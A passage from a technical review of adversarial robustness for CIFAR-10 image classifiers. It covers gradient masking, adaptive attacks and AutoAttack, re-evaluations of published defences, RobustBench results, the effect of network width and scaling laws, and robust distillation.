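- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so if the white-box attack does worse, the gradients are hindering it. Budget checks are similarly simple, and some need no code. One defence, which used an ensemble of networks as an error-correcting code, reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is correct for 10% of CIFAR-10. The defence's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 10%, and the rest of the reported figure came from the attack's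 failure to find adversarial examples.

These signs reveal severe masking much more reliably than mild masking. If a defence weakens PGD by only a few points, PGD will still beat FGSM and black-box attacks, and reach 100% success with a big enough budget.

### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on an analysis of how that defence might cause standard attacks to fail. Adaptive attacks rely largely on two techniques.

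The first replaces a gradient that is useless. If the defence puts a step $f$ in front of a classifier $h$, the attacker runs the image through the real $f$ on the way forward. On the way back, the attacker computes the gradient as if $f$ were something smoother. When $f(x)$ is close to $x$, as with rounding, the simplest choice is to pretend that $f$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x\, h(f(x)) \approx \nabla_z h(z)\big|_{z=f(x)}$$

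The approximation only has to point roughly the right way, because the attacker checks the result on the real defence.

The second technique, known as expectation over transformation, deals with randomness by averaging. The attacker computes the gradient for $m$ random draws $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$ and steps along the sign of the mean:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y; \eta_j)$$

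A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the gradient for each colour value varies from draw to draw with normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation is ten times the size of the average gradient, and that PGD takes steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. The attacker wants to move each value 8 levels from the original, up or down, whichever direction is useful.

| Draws averaged at each step | Chance that a step has the right sign | Average distance moved the right way, after many steps |
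|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.1 of 8 levels |
| 20 | 67% | 6.1 of 8 levels |
| 100 | 84% | 7.5 of 8 levels |

The last column shows where each attack settles, however long it runs. With one draw per step, the value drifts towards the right edge of the budget, but random steps keep pushing it back. So if accuracy stops falling as the attacker adds steps, the attack has converged, but possibly on a poor solution.

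In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences. Nearly all thirteen original papers had already included some adaptive attack, but often the researchers had reused one that worked against an earlier defence without reworking it for their own.

The k-winners-take-all defence is a good example of deliberate gradient masking. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient by measuring the loss at 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the image for each of 100 PGD steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy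 of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all would have given far higher accuracy under attack.

That attack needs at least two million forward passes per image. Attacking 15 images this way on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 takes about as much computation as an ordinary training run of 200 epochs. ResNet-20 needs about a fourteenth as much, so small testbeds make very thorough attacks more practical.

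### Parametric Noise Injection on ResNet-20

The noise defence behind the ResNet-20 numbers in the first section is a harder case, because the suspected masking is mild. Rakin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights of every layer, both in training and at test time. In each layer, the standard deviation of the noise is a learned fraction of the standard deviation of the weights. On ResNet-20 most of the noise ended up near the input. The fraction was 77% in the fifth convolution and below 1% in most later layers.

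| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.6% | 39.1% |
| Noise injection, noise on at test time | 84.9% | 54.5% | 45.9% |
| Noise injection, noise off at test time | 85.5% | 42.6% | 31.5% |

(Another of their tables gives 31.6% for the last figure.)

The claimed gain over plain adversarial training is 6.8 points. Turning the noise off lowers robust accuracy by 14 points but doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The drop could occur because the noise makes the classifier more robust or because it makes PGD-7 less effective at attacking it.

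Rakin and colleagues recognised the problem and argued that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. They checked for the five warning signs and reported that the defence showed none. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps on a ResNet-18. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. They reasoned that more steps should eventually have broken the defence if it worked only because each gradient came from a single random draw.

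The last argument is flawed because, as the toy calculation above shows, a single-draw attack can level off well short of the best attack. A plateau is therefore expected with or without masking. The other checks are too coarse for a gap of 6.8 points. Adversarial images made on a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 left the noisy one with 75% accuracy, so the black-box attack was weaker than the white-box one, but transfer attacks are weak anyway. On Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no noise, images from an independently trained copy left accuracy 14 points higher than PGD-7 did on the network itself. Masking would have to be much worse than suspected for this comparison to reveal it.

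A query attack, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, succeeded on nearly 80% of 200 images against plain adversarial training and on 58% against weight noise. The attack compares outputs for nearly identical images, but weight noise makes the outputs vary even for the same image, so the lower success rate is not independent evidence of robustness.

On a ResNet-20 with four times the usual channels, their noise defence appeared to gain 3 points over plain adversarial training under PGD-7. But the Carlini and Wagner attack needed the same average ℓ2 perturbation, 1.97, to fool the network with either defence. On ResNet-18, the attack needed a larger perturbation against the noise defence, 2.63 compared with 2.39 for plain adversarial training.

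None of these tests averages the gradient over the noise, but Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) did so in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They retrained the defence on ResNet-20 with the original settings and attacked it with versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack that account for the randomness. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the defence did about as well as plain adversarial training at most perturbation sizes and slightly better at large ones. They plot their results without a table, so there is no averaged-gradient number at ε = 8/255 to compare with the 45.9%.

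Switching off the noise changes the classifier, so the noise-off network's 31.5% does not prove that the noisy network's true robust accuracy is that low. The training is a likely reason the noise-off network does worse than one with plain adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that made adversarial training less effective because they weakened the attack that generated the training images, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial images and did not learn to resist them. Single-draw PGD against noisy weights could easily have this effect.

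The robust accuracy that Rakin and colleagues report depends most on test-time noise in ResNet-20, their main testbed, and less in larger networks. The gap between accuracy with the noise on and off was 14 points on ResNet-20 but 5 on ResNet-56. With the noise off, training with noise gave lower accuracy than plain adversarial training on six of the seven networks they tried. The exception was ResNet-56, where it gave 41.6% against 40.1%, so training with noise may do some good in larger networks.

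The measured 45.9% is therefore a valid upper bound on robust accuracy but poor evidence of a 6.8-point gain, though some of the gain may be real. A low-compute experiment would resolve much of this uncertainty by crafting adversarial images on the network with the noise off, where the gradients are exact, and classifying them with the noise on. If accuracy drops below 39.1%, the improvement came from gradient masking.

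### Ensembles that failed for ordinary reasons

Robust accuracy can be overstated even when a defence does not obstruct the attack. One defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing, in the hope that no single perturbation fools them all. It does not seem to mask gradients, and its creators tested it with many attacks. But those attacks were similar to one another, and each ran for only 10 steps, with a step size of a tenth of the perturbation budget. Starting from its original value, a pixel could reach the limit of the budget only if all 10 steps moved it in the same direction.

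Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, and accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining images. More than four fifths of the total drop came from changing two settings and repeating the original attack.

Two other ensembles did no better. The error-correcting ensemble's accuracy fell from 57% to 5% at ε = 0.031 after Tramèr and colleagues removed some operations that made its gradients unstable and targeted each wrong class in turn. The other ensemble combines low-precision networks by majority vote, which has poor gradients, so they attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had found 13.5% with a perturbation budget three times as large.

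The remaining cases show a range of outcomes:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Reported | Re-evaluated | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing the input with random images, plus adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients over the random mixtures |
| One adversarially trained detector per class, used to reject inputs | 30% | 11% | Fooled only the detector for the chosen wrong class |
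| The same detectors, used as the classifier | 55% | 37% | As above |

The accuracy of the first of these fell almost exactly to its baseline model's 42.5%. The detectors used as a classifier ended slightly below the accuracy of standard adversarial training. In both cases the remaining robustness may well have come from the adversarial training, and the rest of the defence added little or nothing.

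### What AutoAttack can miss

With hand-built attacks, the result depends on how hard somebody tried. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that there would be nothing to tune.

The first two of its four attacks are versions of a method called Auto-PGD. It starts with a step of twice the budget and keeps that size while the loss is rising on at least three quarters of the steps. Otherwise it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that removes the scaling problem described earlier:

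$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 6, 4 and 1 the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiply the scores by 100 and it is −200/500, which is the same. (AutoAttack actually uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes one after another.)

The choice of loss affected the attacks' strength more than the choice of steps. With cross-entropy, the best of several ordinary PGD attacks left an average accuracy of 54.8% over 43 models, and Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.0%. With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD lowered it to 48.5%.

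The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes, guided by the network's outputs.

| Component | What it adds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Automatic step sizes | Vanishing gradients, and any other misleading gradients |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | Ignores the scale of the scores | Shattered or otherwise misleading gradients |
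| FAB | Looks for the nearest class boundary | Misleading gradients |
| Square Attack | Needs no gradients | Random outputs, or too few queries |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it found a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded completely on two where AutoAttack only partly succeeded.

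Surprisingly simple defenses can get past all four components. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial images for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate. The front end barely changes the image, is fully differentiable, and even has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients. They also built ensembles that pick one of three models at random for each query.

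Here are their results for ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, on 500 test images, with 99% margins of up to 6 points:

| Accuracy | One network | One, with front end | Random choice of three | Random choice of three, with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% | – | 70% (including Square Attack) |
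| Square Attack alone | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with the front end's gradient skipped | – | 0% | – | 3% |

The front end stops gradient attacks such as PGD, and choosing a network at random from an ensemble stops Square Attack. Each defense alone can still be broken by the other attack, but together they stop both, even though none of these networks has any real robustness. The best such ensemble, built from transformers and convolutional networks, reached 74% under AutoAttack, above the leaderboard's best score of 71.1% at the time, but only 5% under the adaptive attack. When the classifier behind the front end was adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255, the ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive attack.

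AutoAttack has a mode for random defences, which averages gradients over 20 draws but leaves out FAB and Square Attack. It worked well on an ensemble of three different architectures without front ends, where accuracy was 29%, compared with 64% under plain PGD. Boytsov and colleagues warn that if a user runs the standard mode on a random defence, the software prints only a message that is easy to miss. A network can also become random by accident if someone leaves it in training mode, which keeps its dropout layers active.

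### What the leaderboard's rules add

RobustBench bans random choices at test time, which excludes the ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built. Its rules would not obviously exclude a single network with a front end, which is fully differentiable and makes no random choices. One such network, whose classifier was adversarially trained at 8/255, scored 60.8% under the full AutoAttack, about the level of 29th place on the current CIFAR-10 list. Its accuracy fell to 43.6% on adversarial images made using the classifier alone, without the front end.

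The other safeguard is human effort. RobustBench has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for each model, next to AutoAttack's figure. It makes a difference at the very top. A network with an added layer called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack with a substitute gradient for that layer brings it down to 73.10%, behind a plain network at 73.71%. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with images made on the original. The k-winners-take-all entry went from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly by running Square Attack 30 more times. (This is a DenseNet and not the network that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.)

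Only four of the 98 defended models have a best known accuracy more than half a point below the accuracy AutoAttack measured. AutoAttack's figure may be close to the truth for the other 94, most of which appear to use some form of adversarial training. But nobody may have tried a stronger attack on many of them, and the list does not distinguish between these explanations.

The only ResNet-20 on the list comes from *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, a 2019 conference paper. It has a clean accuracy of 78.91% and a robust accuracy of 34.95% under AutoAttack, which is also the best known figure. The column that flags potentially unreliable evaluations reads "Unknown". Plain adversarial training scored 39.1% on ResNet-20, but that doesn't show it is the better defence, because the figure comes from PGD-7. Mądry and colleagues' method scored 50.0% under PGD-7 in their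 paper and 44.04% under AutoAttack on the list. A similar drop would put the ResNet-20 with plain adversarial training at about 33%, with 5 points more clean accuracy than the leaderboard entry, so it is hard to say which is better.

### Attackers make mistakes too

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a current example of this process. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of up to 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. As unusual supporting evidence, they showed that attacking a blank image with "cat" as the target class produced cat-like features, as it does with networks known to be robust.

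In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack worked. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. A sound attack should succeed on every image, but this one succeeded on 60%. That alone made the reported robustness doubtful, whatever the true robustness was.

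They then trained the defence with the released code, which gives a ResNet-152 with 88.9% clean accuracy, and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' predictions in a simpler way | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |
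| Best of this and a similar attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% |

The biggest improvement to the attack came from replacing the step that combines the layers, which was masking gradients, and then transferring the resulting images to the real defence. Averaging over more draws helped up to about 100 draws, five times as many as AutoAttack's random mode uses. With only 100 test images, the sampling error on the final figure is about ±6 points, which is small compared with the 51-point drop.

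The first version of this evaluation was wrong because each stage of the attack applied the perturbation limit to the previous stage's output instead of to the original image. After ten stages, a colour value could have changed by 80 levels when the limit was 8. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, combined their work with a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, and still broke most of the defence.

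They now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a second, independent program. This is a good habit because a successful attack is easy to verify. Anyone with the images can measure how far each differs from the original and run the defended network on it. There is no comparable check for a claim that an attack failed.

### Handing the attack to language models

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to attack them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models could take over the work. An agent gets a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that get past the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects, plus 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course.

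An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The paper's ICML version, published later in 2025, gives higher figures of 87% for the exercises and 37% for the real defences. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so even those figures probably understate what an agent could do today.

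The real defences are hard to attack largely because research code is messy. The exercises also implement defences from the literature, but in readable code. Giving the agent a published paper that had already broken the defence did not help much, which suggests that the bottleneck in early 2025 was making attacks work in unfamiliar code. A later agent might do better partly by remembering published attacks, which exist for some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a success on the benchmark does not definitively show that the original defence is broken.

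The benchmark's developers identified 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code, but they could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. For the other 165, a few hours' effort was not enough even to start an independent attack.

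## Network size and the limits of ResNet-20

The only ResNet-20 on RobustBench scores 39 points lower in robust accuracy than the top network. The top network has more than a thousand times as many parameters, but it was also trained on far more images with a better recipe, so size explains only part of the gap. Experiments that vary only the network's size are more informative about its effect.

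### Why attacked images need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues explain the need for capacity geometrically. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move each point anywhere in a square around it, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole square on the correct side of its boundary. A line that separates the points may cut through some of the squares, in which case the classifier needs a more complicated boundary.

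For example, suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (6, 6) and the other has a single point at (4, 2). The best straight line tolerates an ε of only 0.5, because (4, 2) lies close to the line joining the other two points. But squares of half-width ε around the three points don't touch until ε reaches 2, so a classifier that can bend its boundary around the single point could withstand an ε almost four times as large. A network on CIFAR-10 has to bend its boundary this way around 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and needs enough weights to do so.

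Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they started with a tiny network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. For CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Adversarial training reached a lower loss on attacked images with larger networks. Some small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

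Extra capacity did not make up for a weak attack in training. Networks trained on FGSM images at the full budget had no robustness to PGD. With ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks somewhat better. In Rakin and colleagues' undefended networks, accuracy under FGSM rose from 14.1% to 24.2% as depth increased from 20 to 56 layers and hardly changed with width, but accuracy under PGD-7 was 0.0% at every size.

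### Wider or deeper

Rakin and colleagues also trained seven versions of ResNet-20 with plain adversarial training, as baselines for their noise defence. The table gives the multiply-adds per forward pass, calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 41 million | 92.1% | 83.8% | 46.6% | 39.1% |
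| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 69 million | 92.8% | 85.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 97 million | 93.1% | 85.9% | 48.2% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 125 million | 93.3% | 86.5% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 0.61 million | 91 million | 93.5% | 85.8% | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-20, 2× width | 1.07 million | 161 million | 94.0% | 86.3% | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 4.29 million | 644 million | 94.0% | 87.5% | 54.1% | 46.1% |

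Width helped more reliably than depth. Each increase in width raised robust accuracy. Going from 20 to 32 layers raised it by 3.0 points, but going from 32 to 56 lowered it by 2.0, even though clean accuracy kept rising. The fairest single comparison is between ResNet-44 and the ResNet-20 with 1.5 times the width, which have similar parameter counts, computation and clean accuracy. The wider network's robust accuracy is 1.2 points higher.

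One possible reason is that a deeper ResNet still classifies each image from 64 final numbers, whereas the network with four times the width uses 256. The results are also noisy. Rakin and colleagues report a spread of at most 0.1 points over five trials, but these trials were probably repeated attacks on one trained network, not separate training runs. If retraining changes these networks about as much as it changes a WideResNet-28-10, the 1.2-point lead is probably real, but confirming it would take several training runs.

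Increasing network size improves robust accuracy more than clean accuracy in percentage points, but less in the share of errors removed. Quadrupling the width adds 7.0 points of robust accuracy and 1.9 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training, but it removes only 11% of the errors under attack, compared with 24% of the clean errors. ResNet-20 is already close to the maximum clean accuracy but far from the maximum robust accuracy, so it has far more points to gain under attack.

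This evidence has two larger weaknesses. First, PGD-7 is a weak attack, and how much it overestimates robustness could differ between network sizes. Second, Rakin and colleagues trained every network on an equally weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images alone.

### One setting does not fit every width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, show why a fixed weighting is a problem when networks differ in size. They write the training loss as the clean loss plus a penalty for how much an attack raises it:

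$$L(x) + \beta\,\big[L(x') - L(x)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image and β, which they write as λ, sets the weight on robustness. With β = 1, the clean terms cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' loss. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the equal mix that Rakin and colleagues used. TRADES replaces the bracketed term with its own penalty.

Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34 with TRADES at three widths, three times per setting, and attacked it with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

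| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% (76.26%) | 54.45% (84.44%) | 54.18% (84.90%) |
| 9 | 48.01% (73.78%) | 55.34% (82.77%) | 55.29% (84.13%) |
| 12 | 47.87% (72.29%) | 55.61% (81.59%) | 55.98% (83.59%) |
| 18 | 47.02% (70.13%) | 55.43% (79.97%) | 56.43% (82.21%) |

The best β is 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. At β = 6, which was the standard setting, the width-5 network is slightly ahead of the width-10 network, but at β = 18 it is one point behind. Researchers often tuned β on a ResNet-18 and then used the same value for a large network, which could make them underestimate the large network.

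The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the shift in the best β. A lead of 0.27 points is within the variation between runs, and it disappears under other attacks. Under FAB, a component of AutoAttack, width 10 leads 52.68% to 52.13% even at β = 6. The reversal is larger for plain adversarial training, where width 5 leads by 1.1 points at β = 1.25 and trails by 1.7 at β = 2, but Wu and colleagues report those results only for PGD-20. The shift in the best β appeared under all four attacks they tried. Out of 6, 12 and 18, width 5 did best at 12 and width 10 at 18. Raising β from 6 to 18 improved the widest network's accuracy by 2.25 points under PGD-20 and 1.38 under FAB. The pattern was weaker on DenseNet, another architecture.

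A β of 0.5 is lower than any that Wu and colleagues tried, and low values hurt their wide networks most. The ResNet-20 table therefore probably understates how much extra width can help.

ResNet-20's 39.1% robust accuracy understates what small networks can do. Wu and colleagues' narrowest network has the same channels and number of blocks as ResNet-32, and about the same number of parameters. With plain adversarial training at β = 1.25, it kept 49.2% accuracy under PGD-20, while Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-32 kept 42.1% under the weaker PGD-7. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 74.0% compared with 85.6%. Other training details differed too, but the ResNet-20 result clearly reflects one particular trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, not a ceiling for networks of that size.

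Wu and colleagues explain the shift by perturbation stability, the share of images on which the attack doesn't change the network's prediction, correct or not. At a fixed β, wider networks have lower stability; at β = 6, for example, it falls from 69.3% at width 1 to 67.3% at width 10. They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and therefore need a heavier penalty.

That conclusion is too strong, because stability also counts images that a network gets wrong both before and after the attack. Their share, which is stability minus robust accuracy, falls from 21.5% at width 1 to 13.1% at width 10, more than accounting for the drop in stability. Among the images a network initially gets right, 62.7% are still classified correctly after the attack at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10. So the wide network is not more fragile on these images, although it still benefits from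 a larger β.

Their theoretical argument concerns the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change near an image. If this constant is $K$, an attack with budget ε can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon K$. For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of width $m$, whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that the gradient grows no faster than $\sqrt{mH}$. They also measured gradients during training on CIFAR-10 and found them generally larger in wider networks, which the upper bound alone does not prove.

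Small networks can still help find the right β for large ones. Wu and colleagues found that the ratio of clean loss to penalty carried over from a very narrow network to a wide one, though the value of β did not. They tuned β on the narrow network, recorded the final ratio, and then adjusted β automatically while the wide network trained to keep that ratio. At width 10, this gave 56.46% accuracy under PGD-20 and took 50 GPU-hours, including the tuning. Trying six values of β directly gave 56.43% and took 192 GPU-hours.

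### Larger networks on the leaderboard

Two papers with entries on RobustBench each applied one method to networks of several sizes. The 2021 work by Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated training images, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used 1 million. The scores are for AutoAttack combined with a further attack, except for the second paper's PreActResNet-18, which has only an AutoAttack score.

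| Network | Parameters | Gowal and colleagues | *Fixing Data Augmentation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 58.50% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 63.38% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 66.10% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | – | 64.58% |

Robust accuracy rises with size in both columns, but each additional point takes more parameters than the last. In Gowal and colleagues' series, the first 25 million additional parameters add 4.9 points and the next 230 million add 2.7. The deepest network in the other series gains only 0.4 points from about 150 million more parameters. Clean accuracy changes much less, rising from 87.35% to 88.74% in Gowal and colleagues' series.

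A better training method can help as much as a much larger network. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, trained on 20 million higher-quality generated images, scores 67.31%, more than the 2021 WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. Neither series includes a network close to ResNet-20 in size.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) developed such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of image generators and varied in quality, as measured by a standard distance between generated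 and real images. With rare exceptions, no network was trained on the same image twice, so the fits describe the value of new images rather than repeated ones. They trained all the networks with TRADES at β = 5.

The main formula, with the exponents renamed to avoid a clash with β, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second the loss due to limited data, and $E$ what would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to 40 runs with one generator, fitted the quality terms to three more, and found that it also predicted the losses for two that they had held back.

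According to this formula, no amount of data can remove the first term, so every network size has its own floor. The floor for ResNet-20 is unknown because the smallest network in the fit is about 22 times larger.

The fit also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training images. With high-quality images, the two should grow at almost the same rate, so ten times the computation should go to about three times as many of each. By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Reducing the network below the best size adds little training computation at first. They estimate that a network half as large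 can reach the same loss with about 10% more.

With a larger budget, they trained a WideResNet-94-16 to 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. As of April 2026, no model on RobustBench had surpassed this robust accuracy, discounting MeanSparse, whose higher AutoAttack score did not hold under the stronger attack described earlier. Wang still listed the original in first place in June 2026.

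Bartoldson and colleagues predict that further scaling will raise robust accuracy slowly to a plateau near 90%, even with perfect training images. Reaching that plateau would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time. The 73.71% network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

The slow progress is easier to believe than the height of the plateau, which is extrapolated over almost nine orders of magnitude. Two of the three fitted formulas include a constant $E$, so they predict a plateau by construction. The third is a simple power law with no plateau. For one of the generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, already below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 that the other two give. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, and we can't tell from those runs which formula is right so far beyond them.

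### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Another reason to expect accuracy under attack to stay below 100% is that a permitted change might turn a picture of a horse into something people see as a different animal. A classifier that agrees with people would then give the image a new label and be marked wrong, and no defence should be able to prevent this.

To find out how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most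 of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a fairly clear example of that class.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

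The match may be partly a coincidence. The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25% lower than their score on the unmodified versions. They must therefore have mislabelled at least a tenth of the unmodified images, and these errors account for perhaps 3 of the 9.5 points between them and a perfect score. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. Three raters from the research team are also a small and rather expert sample.

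Still, the basic finding is convincing, since anyone can check it by looking at the images. It matters mostly for models at the top of the leaderboard. For a ResNet-20 that fails on 60% of the test set, a few percent of impossible images account for only a small part of those failures.

### Teaching a small network with a large one

Robust distillation tries to make a small network more robust without enlarging it. A large robust network, the teacher, stays fixed while a small student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. These probabilities contain more information than a label, since they might show, for example, that a particular cat looks a little like a dog.

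Two October 2026 papers by the same group give AutoAttack results for recent versions of this idea. CGARD, the method by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, searches for two altered copies of each training image at once. One copy makes the student's answer differ as much as possible from the teacher's. The other must leave the teacher at least as confident in the true label as it is on the clean image. The student then learns from the teacher's answers to both copies.

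*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first distils a student in the usual way, then freezes it and uses its outputs to refine the teacher for 20 epochs. The refined teacher then trains the same student for another 30 epochs.

The table shows the results with one teacher, a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Training | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.04% (82.50%) | 45.11% (79.99%) |
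| The teacher's own training method | 50.01% (83.43%) | 47.12% (80.05%) |
| AdaAD+IGDM, an earlier distillation method | 52.65% (83.78%) | 50.34% (81.48%) |
| CGARD | 52.46% (82.96%) | 50.86% (82.19%) |
| CARD, added to AdaAD+IGDM | 53.10% (84.06%) | 50.37% (81.73%) |
| The teacher itself | 54.33% (84.75%) | 54.33% (84.75%) |

Compared with plain adversarial training, the best students gain 5.1 points on ResNet-18 and 5.8 on MobileNet-V2, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Both networks gain about 2 of those points without a teacher when they train with the teacher's own method. Distillation then closes about 70% of the remaining gap to the teacher for ResNet-18 and about half for MobileNet-V2.

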